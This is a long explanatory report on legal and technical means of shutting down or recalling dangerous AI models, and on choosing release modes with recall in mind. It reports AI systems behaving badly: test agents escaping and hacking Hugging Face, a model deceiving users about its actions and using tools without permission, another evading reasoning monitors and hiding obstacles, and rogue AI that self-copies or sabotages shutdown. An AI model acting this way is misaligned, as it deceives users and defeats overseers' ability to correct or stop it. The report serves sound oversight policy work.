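Vermeer considers using other AI systems against a rogue AI relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. One kind would copy itself widely and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal the machines it used. But to succeed, it might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and its operators might then be unable to stop it either.

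## Legal powers to order a shutdown or recall

If a company that could stop a dangerous model refuses to, officials need the legal power to force it. The United States has no law written for this. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Colgan and colleagues found that officials also have no quick and lawful way to cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. The European Union has had an enforceable recall power since August 2026. Members of Congress and California's governor have proposed other powers, but none had become law by early December.

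| Law or proposal | Who could order a stop | When | Release modes it would reach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | When the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | All four on paper, but a provider can't disable copies that others hold | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident of a kind the bill defines | Developer-served and cloud-hosted; customer-held is unclear; probably not open weights alone | Introduced July 23, not passed |
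| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The company itself | When the company decides | Advanced models sold in the United States | Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast-track vote on September 16 |
| California's recommendations | State officials | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | Depends on a bill that nobody has introduced yet | Legislators return on December 7 |
| California's SB 1047 | No official directly, though the state could sue | Not applicable | Copies the developer controls | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

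### The European Union's recall power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

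A company that publishes weights is also a provider. The Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. So the Commission could order the French developer Mistral to recall an open-weight model, but Mistral could do little more than delete its own upload.

The Commission can ask a provider for documents, evaluate the model and discuss remedies before it orders anything. This process seems better suited to a persistently unsafe model than to an agent that is currently breaking into hospital networks. The power also concerns models on the European market, so it is poorly suited to a research prototype that a developer runs only internally.

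### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

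- stop inference of a model
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the model down

Companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The bill borrows the idea of graduated deployment corrections, including slowing inference, reducing the model's computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Under the bill's text, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring this graduated framework, and would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, instead presents the framework as one the Act would establish.

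The emergency power has firmer limits. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the incident. The company would have to comply, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had finished. CISA would then check that the company had complied, for example by inspecting the site. Such a check might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked for six days in July 2026.

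The company would have 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

Fines would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. A company that ignored an order for 18 days, about as long as Claude Fable 5 was offline, could owe $360 million. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed the smallest covered company's daily revenue from it.

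One clause could weaken these penalties by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a routine drill. But a company whose off switch failed during an attack might also claim the 30 days, and an agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

### When the Secretary could act

The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

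- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

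The Secretary could use the emergency power earlier against a rogue AI than against misuse. The Secretary could act against a model that concealed what it was doing from its monitors before it hurt anyone, but would probably have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage if a model followed a terrorist's instructions.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, credible risk appears only in connection with the graduated framework, and an emergency order requires that an incident has already occurred.

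Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in the case of Claude Fable 5, and offers the bill as a solution. But the researchers' report that led to the order described a jailbreak with no known victims. Unless officials had evidence of something worse, they would have had trouble fitting it into any of the four categories. The bill might therefore have protected Anthropic from the order, which is a point in its favour if the order was a mistake. Officials who wanted the model offline would still have needed the export rules.

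### Which companies and models the bill would cover

To be a covered entity, a company would have to operate a covered model or a system that incorporates one, offer the model to others through an interface, hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and, together with its affiliates, have earned the $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A firm that only publishes weights appears to fail the second condition. An interface and a hosted service both let people use a model that somebody else is running, whereas a download gives them the model itself, though one could argue that a download page is a similar mechanism. The firm might also fail the revenue test, since it gives the weights away. If a large cloud company hosted the same model and earned enough from it, the cloud company could be a covered entity, but an order would stop only the copies it hosts.

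Some companies sell access to some models through an API and publish the weights of others. The API business makes such a company a covered entity, so it must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". If that includes models whose weights it has published, the company could not comply, because nobody can stop inference on copies that others have downloaded. Read literally, the bill would stop such companies from publishing large models, while a firm with no API could continue to publish them.

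The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entities and technology within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available. A later rule could therefore cover publishers of open weights or explicitly exempt them. But regulators who wanted to be able to shut a model down would have to act before its weights were published.

Customer-held models raise a similar problem. A hospital that runs a licensed model for its own staff probably isn't offering it to a third party, so the duty would fall on the developer, if on anyone. To meet it, the developer might need a way to remotely shut down the model on the hospital's servers. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a developer that keeps this kind of control to comply with one law could become unacceptable to the military under another.

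Companies that build products on other firms' models could also fall under the Act. Alex Goryachev points out that such a company can shut down only its own integration, and he advises settling responsibility for shutdown before signing a contract. An order to such a company would protect its customers but would not affect the model's use elsewhere.

The bill defines a covered model as one whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 104 days. If the price fell to $1, a developer could use twice as much computing power without reaching the threshold. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, dangerous models could eventually fall below the threshold unless the Secretary changes the definition.

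### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

The bill's sponsors also cite the Hugging Face break-in as a problem the Act would address, but the drafters can't have had it in mind. The text is dated July 13, 2026, the last day of the break-in and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it.

All four kinds of covered incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped, so the company could argue that the exclusion covers everything they did to get the answers.

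The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. This reply is strong but not conclusive, because the bill never defines "other structured testing" or expressly requires it to be controlled. The government could still argue that the agents left the test when they attacked a company that had never agreed to take part. That is the more sensible reading, but a company facing daily fines would have good reason to dispute it.

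The break-in would also have to fit one of the four categories. Nobody has reported deaths or $100 million in damage, so the most likely fit is loss of control. OpenAI might argue that its agents were pursuing the goal it gave them, a high score, and that only their method was terrible. The government could point out that the agents broke through restrictions on their internet access, which resembles one of the bill's examples.

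It is unclear whether the bill covers the prototype that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI had never offered to anyone or earned money from. The prototype is excluded if the conditions for a covered entity apply to each model separately, but covered if OpenAI qualifies through its commercial models and then owes the same duties for everything it runs. The bill refers to a covered technology "of such covered entity", which favours the second reading but doesn't make it certain.

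The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 also happened during cybersecurity tests, so a broad reading of the exemption would cover most of the events that made the bill topical. Congress could avoid this by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

Even if the break-in had counted, the Act would not have stopped it, because OpenAI itself made the connection only a week after the attack ended and officials could hardly have known sooner. The audit, the preserved records and the report to Congress that must follow an emergency order would have been more useful, because most of what outsiders know about the shutdown still comes from OpenAI.

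### The other bills in Congress

Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, among recent proposals to require kill switches. They note that only some would let officials order a shutdown.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the developer decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses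 prescriptions. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused, saying that another study could delay action.

Paul's objection is somewhat persuasive against a requirement with no size limit. The House bill's thresholds would exempt most makers of medical software, though not necessarily a very large one that sold a product built on a leading model. Its rules on backups and proportionate orders also partly address the concern, because officials could slow a model down or move a hospital to an older version.

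Kennedy's proposal to require an off switch would have helped little in June, because Anthropic already had a working one for Fable 5 and disagreed with the government about whether to use it. The requirement would make a difference for a company that had never built a switch, or had never checked that it worked on every copy.

None of these bills has much time left. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on AI bills from Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone.

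### California's vetoed bill and its new proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model. The requirement would therefore have covered internal prototypes, which the federal bill may miss.

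In the final version of SB 1047, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. A developer could have published weights without promising to shut down copies held by other people, so the shutdown duty would not have covered a dangerous model's downloaded copies.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He revived the idea two years later, after a summer of rogue AI incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), dated September 18, he told a state agency to study whether a kill switch for frontier models was feasible and would work, with an independent organisation continually verifying it. The order gave nobody the power to shut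 a model down. Newsom also asked the agency to consider a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent cases at large developers, which is clearer than the federal bill's exemption for testing.

Four outside experts advised on the answer. One of them, the former White House official Jason Goldman, said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that whether a model can be reliably shut down is among the hardest questions in the field.

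According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the November 18 recommendations say that companies should have verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to act. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, and they would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

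California has more power over AI companies than most states because so many of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters there. If the state ordered either company to stop serving a model, that model could become unavailable worldwide. California would find it much harder to enforce an order against a company elsewhere that publishes weights, or against the people who had downloaded them.

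Verification can't start until the state publishes its criteria for approving independent verification organisations, which it has until May 1, 2027 to do. Those organisations would also need to be independent enough of the companies they test. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The advisers therefore suggest that officials could assign auditors themselves.

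Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Until legislators agree on a text, no one can tell what would count as an emergency, how a company could appeal, or whether a developer would be responsible for copies it doesn't control.

### Who should hold the power

A company usually understands its model better than officials do and can stop it faster, but doing so loses it money. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests two days after its agents caused an outage. Governments don't have that conflict of interest, but they may have weak evidence or other reasons for wanting a model offline. California's proposal is an attempt at compromise in which the state would step in only after a company refused.

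*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that lawmakers want kill switches but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This is fair criticism of California's recommendations and of Kennedy's public description of the Senate bill. The AI Kill Switch Act does name an official, a set of companies and four triggers. Its weakness is that it defines loss of control broadly enough to include a model that merely disobeys its operator in some "high-stakes context", which could describe a fairly ordinary malfunction.

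The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They accuse the House bill's supporters of basing policy on science fiction, such as an AI that changes its own passwords and locks out the people trying to stop it. That scenario looked less fanciful after July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. It also exposes a limit of shutdown orders, because an order to use a kill switch is useless if the AI has already disabled the switch.

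Supporters reply that this is why companies should build and maintain the controls in advance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law currently guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the controls to a car's brakes, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. That may be true of customers who fear a rogue agent, but a law that makes shutdown orders easier may appeal less to foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight because of an American order.

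Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The House bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to be able to stop their systems and having CISA check that they can. But its emergency orders go to covered AI companies, so if a model were running on machines those companies didn't control, the orders would not reach an uninvolved data-centre landlord or electricity utility.

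The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. A British power would reach some dangerous systems, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain has its own data centres. But a British official can't switch off servers in Texas, and blocking a model's website in Britain wouldn't stop an agent from attacking British hospitals. The argument is a better reason to seek agreements with other countries than to have no power at home.

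Newsom faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and has responded by asking Congress to adopt California's framework as a minimum standard rather than a maximum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even a federal law would leave the regulation of models run abroad to foreign governments.

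## Choosing a release mode with later recall in mind

A government can order a shutdown, but the release mode limits how many copies the order will reach. Although the developer picks that mode before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, it can estimate what a recall would achieve under each mode and choose accordingly.

### How long a danger would last

The first of two illustrations compares the modes by days of exposure, where one day means every copy of a dangerous model running for a day:

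exposure = D + r(H − D)

The delay D is the number of days it takes to detect the danger, decide on a recall and carry it out. The horizon H is the number of days over which the danger matters, and r is the share of copies that keep running after the recall. Every copy runs for the first D days, and the share r runs for the remaining H − D days.

Suppose the horizon is a year, because by then defenders will have fixed the flaws that the model exploits. Suppose also that for every release mode, people need 10 days to notice the danger and two more to decide what to do. The modes then differ only in how long the recall itself takes and how many copies remain afterward.

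| Release mode | Days to carry out the recall | D | r | Exposure in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-served | 0.1 | 12.1 | 0.01 | About 16 |
| Cloud-hosted | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.02 | About 20 |
| Customer-held | 14 | 26 | 0.2 | About 94 |
| Open weights | 1 | 13 | 0.9 | About 330 |

These numbers are illustrative, but recent cases make some of them plausible. It took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI, and Anthropic announced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 about 0.15 days after the government's letter arrived. OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint in July, which is a good reason not to set r at zero, even for a model that never left the company.

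The 0.9 for open weights is more of a guess. If r measured use instead of copies and the main hosting companies cooperated, it might fall to 0.3. Exposure would then be about 119 days, still the longest in the table.

For the developer-served model, 12 of the 16 days of exposure pass before anyone acts. If better monitoring cut the time to notice the danger from 10 days to five, exposure would fall to about 11 days. For the open model, the same improvement would save only half a day, because nine-tenths of the copies keep running no matter when the recall happens. Removing another tenth of the copies would save 35 days. So a developer that serves its own model should spend heavily on monitoring, while one that plans to publish its model has to do most of its safety work before release.

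The horizon also matters much more for open weights. If the danger lasts two years instead of one, exposure rises from 16 days to 19 for the developer-served model but roughly doubles, to 658 days, for the open model.

The formula treats D and r as separate, but r grows with D if a model is spreading. Suppose a rogue AI starts copying itself out of the developer's data centre, and the share of copies beyond the developer's reach is 0.1% at first and doubles every three days. After 12 days the share is 1.6%, and a recall then leaves an exposure of about 18 days. After 24 days the share is 25.6% and the exposure is about 111 days, so doubling the delay makes the exposure about six times as long. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the surviving copies stop multiplying on the day of the recall.

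The formula also counts every copy equally, so it understates the danger from a single server in the hands of a rogue AI.

### What it is worth to be able to change course

A developer may reasonably accept a long exposure if the model is very unlikely to be dangerous and publishing it would do a lot of good. It can also serve the model first and publish the weights later, but it can't undo publication. Serving first therefore has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

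When OpenAI postponed its open model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as one reason that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that model, gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4o. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

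The second illustration uses invented values to compare publishing a model with serving it first. Publishing is worth 100 if the model is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Serving it first is worth only 80 if the model is safe, because outsiders can do less with it. If the model is dangerous, the developer has an 80% chance of catching the problem in time, which limits the loss to 50. Otherwise the loss is 1,000, the same as with publishing. Serving a dangerous model is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−1,000), or −240.

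If the chance of danger is 5%, the expected values are:

- publish first: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45
- serve first: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−240) = 64

For any chance of danger p, publishing is worth 100 − 1,100p and serving first is worth 80 − 320p. The two are equal when p is 20 ÷ 780, or about 2.6%. Below that, the developer does better by publishing immediately. Above about 9%, publishing does more harm than good on average. Above 25%, serving does too, and the developer should keep the model unreleased.

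Serving first is worth much less if the developer is bad at catching problems. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, serving it first is better than publishing it immediately only if the developer has more than a 40% chance of catching a dangerous model in time. A company that offers an API but hardly looks at the traffic gets little use out of the option to recall the model, despite what it gave up to keep that option.

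Serving the model first also produces evidence about whether it is dangerous. Suppose the developer serves it for several months and finds no sign of danger. A safe model would always pass this trial, and a dangerous one would pass 20% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous therefore falls from 5% to 0.01 ÷ 0.96, or about 1%. That is below the break-even point, so the developer has a good case for publishing.

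This argument has a serious problem, however. Customers of an API can't alter the weights, so an uneventful trial is weak evidence of how the model will behave after someone removes its refusals. Suppose the danger appears only in altered copies, and serving the model has a 10% chance of revealing it. Then an uneventful trial lowers the probability of danger only from 5% to about 4.5%. Publishing the weights would be worth about 50, while continuing to serve the model would be worth 80, since nobody can make the dangerous version while the weights stay private. A developer therefore needs separate tests for this kind of danger.

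The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss from a dangerous model were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point would drop to 0.25%. No existing test can distinguish a 0.2% chance of a model causing a catastrophe from a 0.3% chance, so for dangers of that size, the calculation mostly shows that a developer would need far more certainty than it can get.

The loss can also be smaller than it looks if a similar open model is already available, because attackers gain little from another one. With a loss of only 100, the break-even point rises to about 33%. OpenAI reasoned similarly before it published gpt-oss, and the argument is sound as long as the existing model is as dangerous as the new one.

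### Releasing a model in stages

A developer has more choices than serving a model or publishing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute suggests moving towards openness in steps and watching what happens at each one. A developer can begin with customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on September 3, 2026, and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had already slowed the release to allow more safety testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each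 step.

OpenAI phased in the model's abilities as well as its users. Before the launch, it said that a group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first, and that more people working on defence would get them later. It also promised monitoring that could stop apparently unauthorised activity. OpenAI would keep the weights throughout, so it could withdraw the model at any stage.

A few days is a short trial, though. In the first illustration, people take 10 days to notice a danger, so the model would reach the general public before anyone noticed it. Users noticed the flattery in the faulty GPT-4o update within about three days, but flattery is easy to see, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

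Small trials are also bad at finding rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. In a trial of a million conversations, the fault should appear about ten times, but by then the model is in wide use. A developer can partly make up for a small trial by choosing early users who will test the model hard, such as professional security testers.

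Casper and colleagues recommend staged release for models that a developer plans to publish eventually. Partial access lets the developer see unexpected uses and change its safeguards, or its plans, while it still can. This works only if the early stages keep the weights private. Sending the weights to a small group may be a sensible way to help researchers, but given the LLaMA leak, a developer that does so should plan as if everyone will soon have them.

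### Testing the model as an attacker would change it

Before publishing weights, a developer has to find out what the model can do after a hostile user has altered it. In hostile (or adversarial) fine-tuning, testers act as the attacker. They remove the model's refusals, train it further on material from a dangerous field, connect it to tools, and measure how much it helps with a task such as a cyberattack.

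In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than other models, open or closed, and published the weights in August. Hundreds of versions without refusals have since appeared, as OpenAI had assumed when it ran the test.

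This was much better than testing only the version that refuses harmful requests. But the comparison with closed models is weaker than the one with other open models, which matters most, because a closed model's developer can still block attackers or withdraw it. Even if gpt-oss could do no more than an existing closed model, publishing it would put those abilities beyond recall.

Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a "moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Each new release raises the level against which the next one is judged. If each new model were allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the best existing one, the eighth release would be more than twice as dangerous as the original model, even though no single step would have looked substantial.

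One developer's careful testing doesn't oblige others to do the same, either. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues (2025) found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. They add that Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

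The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing open models. Auditors who can only send questions to a model can't measure what it would do after modification. An outside auditor would also address part of the complaint about gpt-oss, since the developer would no longer be the only one evaluating its own model.

Casper and colleagues caution that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A test result should therefore include the testers' budget. For example, it could state that the model stayed below a danger threshold after testers spent $100,000 altering it. The budget also has to allow for the years that the file will remain available. If the cost of the same attack halves every year, it will fall to $12,500 after three years, which many more people can afford.

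Testers should also check changes made without harmful intent. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the damage. A company could therefore publish a dangerous derivative without knowing.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The institute's other top technique is filtering the training data. Before training begins, a developer removes texts on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information on that subject, but filtering leaves much less of it in the model, so an attacker gains less by removing the refusals.

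Researchers from the institute, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, and that it caused no significant loss of general performance. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

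These results are encouraging, but people need only minutes to undo existing tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a finished model hard to alter, so ten times as much resistance can still be too little. Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues note that critics have found such methods either easy to get around or harmful to useful abilities, but think it is too early to dismiss them. A developer can reasonably use them as an extra obstacle, but shouldn't publish a model that would be dangerous without them.

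Filtering doesn't work equally well for every danger:

| What the developer wants to prevent | Evidence on filtering |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of a whole field, such as biological weapons | Several studies found large reductions, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective |
| Narrow scientific topics | It has not produced lasting safeguards |
| Tendencies, such as toxic language or complying with harmful requests | It has not produced lasting safeguards |
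| Hacking | An open question, because attack and defence use much of the same knowledge |

The last row shows a serious gap, because hacking was the danger in most of the 2026 incidents. A model that knows nothing about security flaws would be useless for finding and fixing them, and probably worse at ordinary programming. Filtering therefore looks much more promising for a model whose main danger is biology.

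A model trained on well-filtered data can still read a document that a user gives it, so an expert who has the papers that were filtered out could supply them or train the model on them. Filtering would still stop a novice who doesn't know which papers to look for. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether a model might work out dangerous knowledge from harmless texts.

A developer has to filter the training data before the main training run, and may not learn that the filter failed until the run is over. It might then have to retrain the model from scratch or keep the weights private. A company should therefore decide before training whether it wants to publish the weights. If it trains a model for its own API and only considers publishing it a year later, it has probably missed its best chance to make publication safe.

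Developers can also publish a content filter alongside the weights. Anyone who has the model can switch the filter off, so it doesn't stop attackers. The institute still recommends it because it protects honest users from accidents, and companies that build products on the model don't have to write their own.

### Conditions for moving to a more open mode

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For some future models, they suggest giving weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers get access to restricted medical data. They don't set numerical thresholds, and the right ones will differ between dangers. But each move towards openness removes particular ways of recalling a model, so a developer can base its conditions for each move on which of these it would lose.

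| Move | What becomes harder | Conditions to meet first |
|---|---|---|
| From internal use to a small group of API customers | Keeping the model's effects inside the company | Staff know where every copy runs and have practised a full shutdown |
| From a small group to all API customers | Knowing who each user is | The trial has lasted longer than the company usually takes to notice a fault, and a fallback model has passed the same tests |
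| From the developer's API to cloud platforms | Seeing the traffic and stopping the model directly | Each cloud company has agreed to a deadline for withdrawal and met it in a drill |
| From cloud platforms to customers' own machines | Stopping the model quickly | Licences expire after a short period, and customers have agreed to report incidents |
| From any of these to open weights | Stopping the model at all | Independent testers have altered the model with a generous budget, and even the worst version they produced is acceptable |

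In the first four rows, the developer can make up for weak evidence about the model with strong controls. In the last row, it has to rely on the evidence, because publication will remove the controls. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice accepts that developers can't easily monitor open models after release, and so emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

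Before it has customers who would object, a developer should also write down what would make it stop the release or move back a stage. Sales teams and partners will press for the next stage once the model is popular. A rule such as "no wider release until 30 days after the last unexplained incident" is crude, but it is harder to argue away than a promise to be careful.

These conditions don't have to keep a model closed forever. A developer can repeat its tests as defences improve. A model that was too dangerous to publish at launch may be harmless two years later, once software makers have fixed the flaws it could exploit. Such a change is more plausible for hacking than for biology, where a recipe for a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades.

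### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The safest time to withdraw a model is before anyone outside the company depends on it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

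*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

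Both faults would have made a later recall harder. If a model misreports its actions, users have less reason to complain, so the developer takes longer to notice a problem and D goes up. If it also uses outside services without permission, it can leave behind accounts and programs that keep working after the developer has stopped the model. OpenAI could have served the model and relied on being able to withdraw it, but these faults weaken that safeguard.

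The decision was expensive because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, which many business customers pay for. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable.

Cancelling a release doesn't remove the model from the company's own computers. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face had never been released either. Jain said that OpenAI wants model development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users, but deciding whether to release a model addresses only the risk from shipping it.

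OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. According to its system card, a report on its safety tests, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That fault sounds similar to one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be milder.

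The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these changes make the alignment results less reassuring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he argues that tests will become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

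Jain's explanation and the system card both use GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. Comparing a model with its predecessor can stop one that is clearly worse, as it did in September, but it doesn't show whether the predecessor was safe enough. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". If that is right, OpenAI will need to be able to withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra, and it can still withdraw the copies it serves through ChatGPT and its API.

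## Whether published weights weaken or strengthen defence

Supporters of open weights object that a developer who can withdraw a model, as OpenAI can with GPT-6.2 Astra, can also take it away from people who use it for defence. Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns misuse. But the best reason for keeping models recallable is the danger of a rogue AI, and much of the case for publishing weights doesn't address that danger.

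### The case for keeping models recallable

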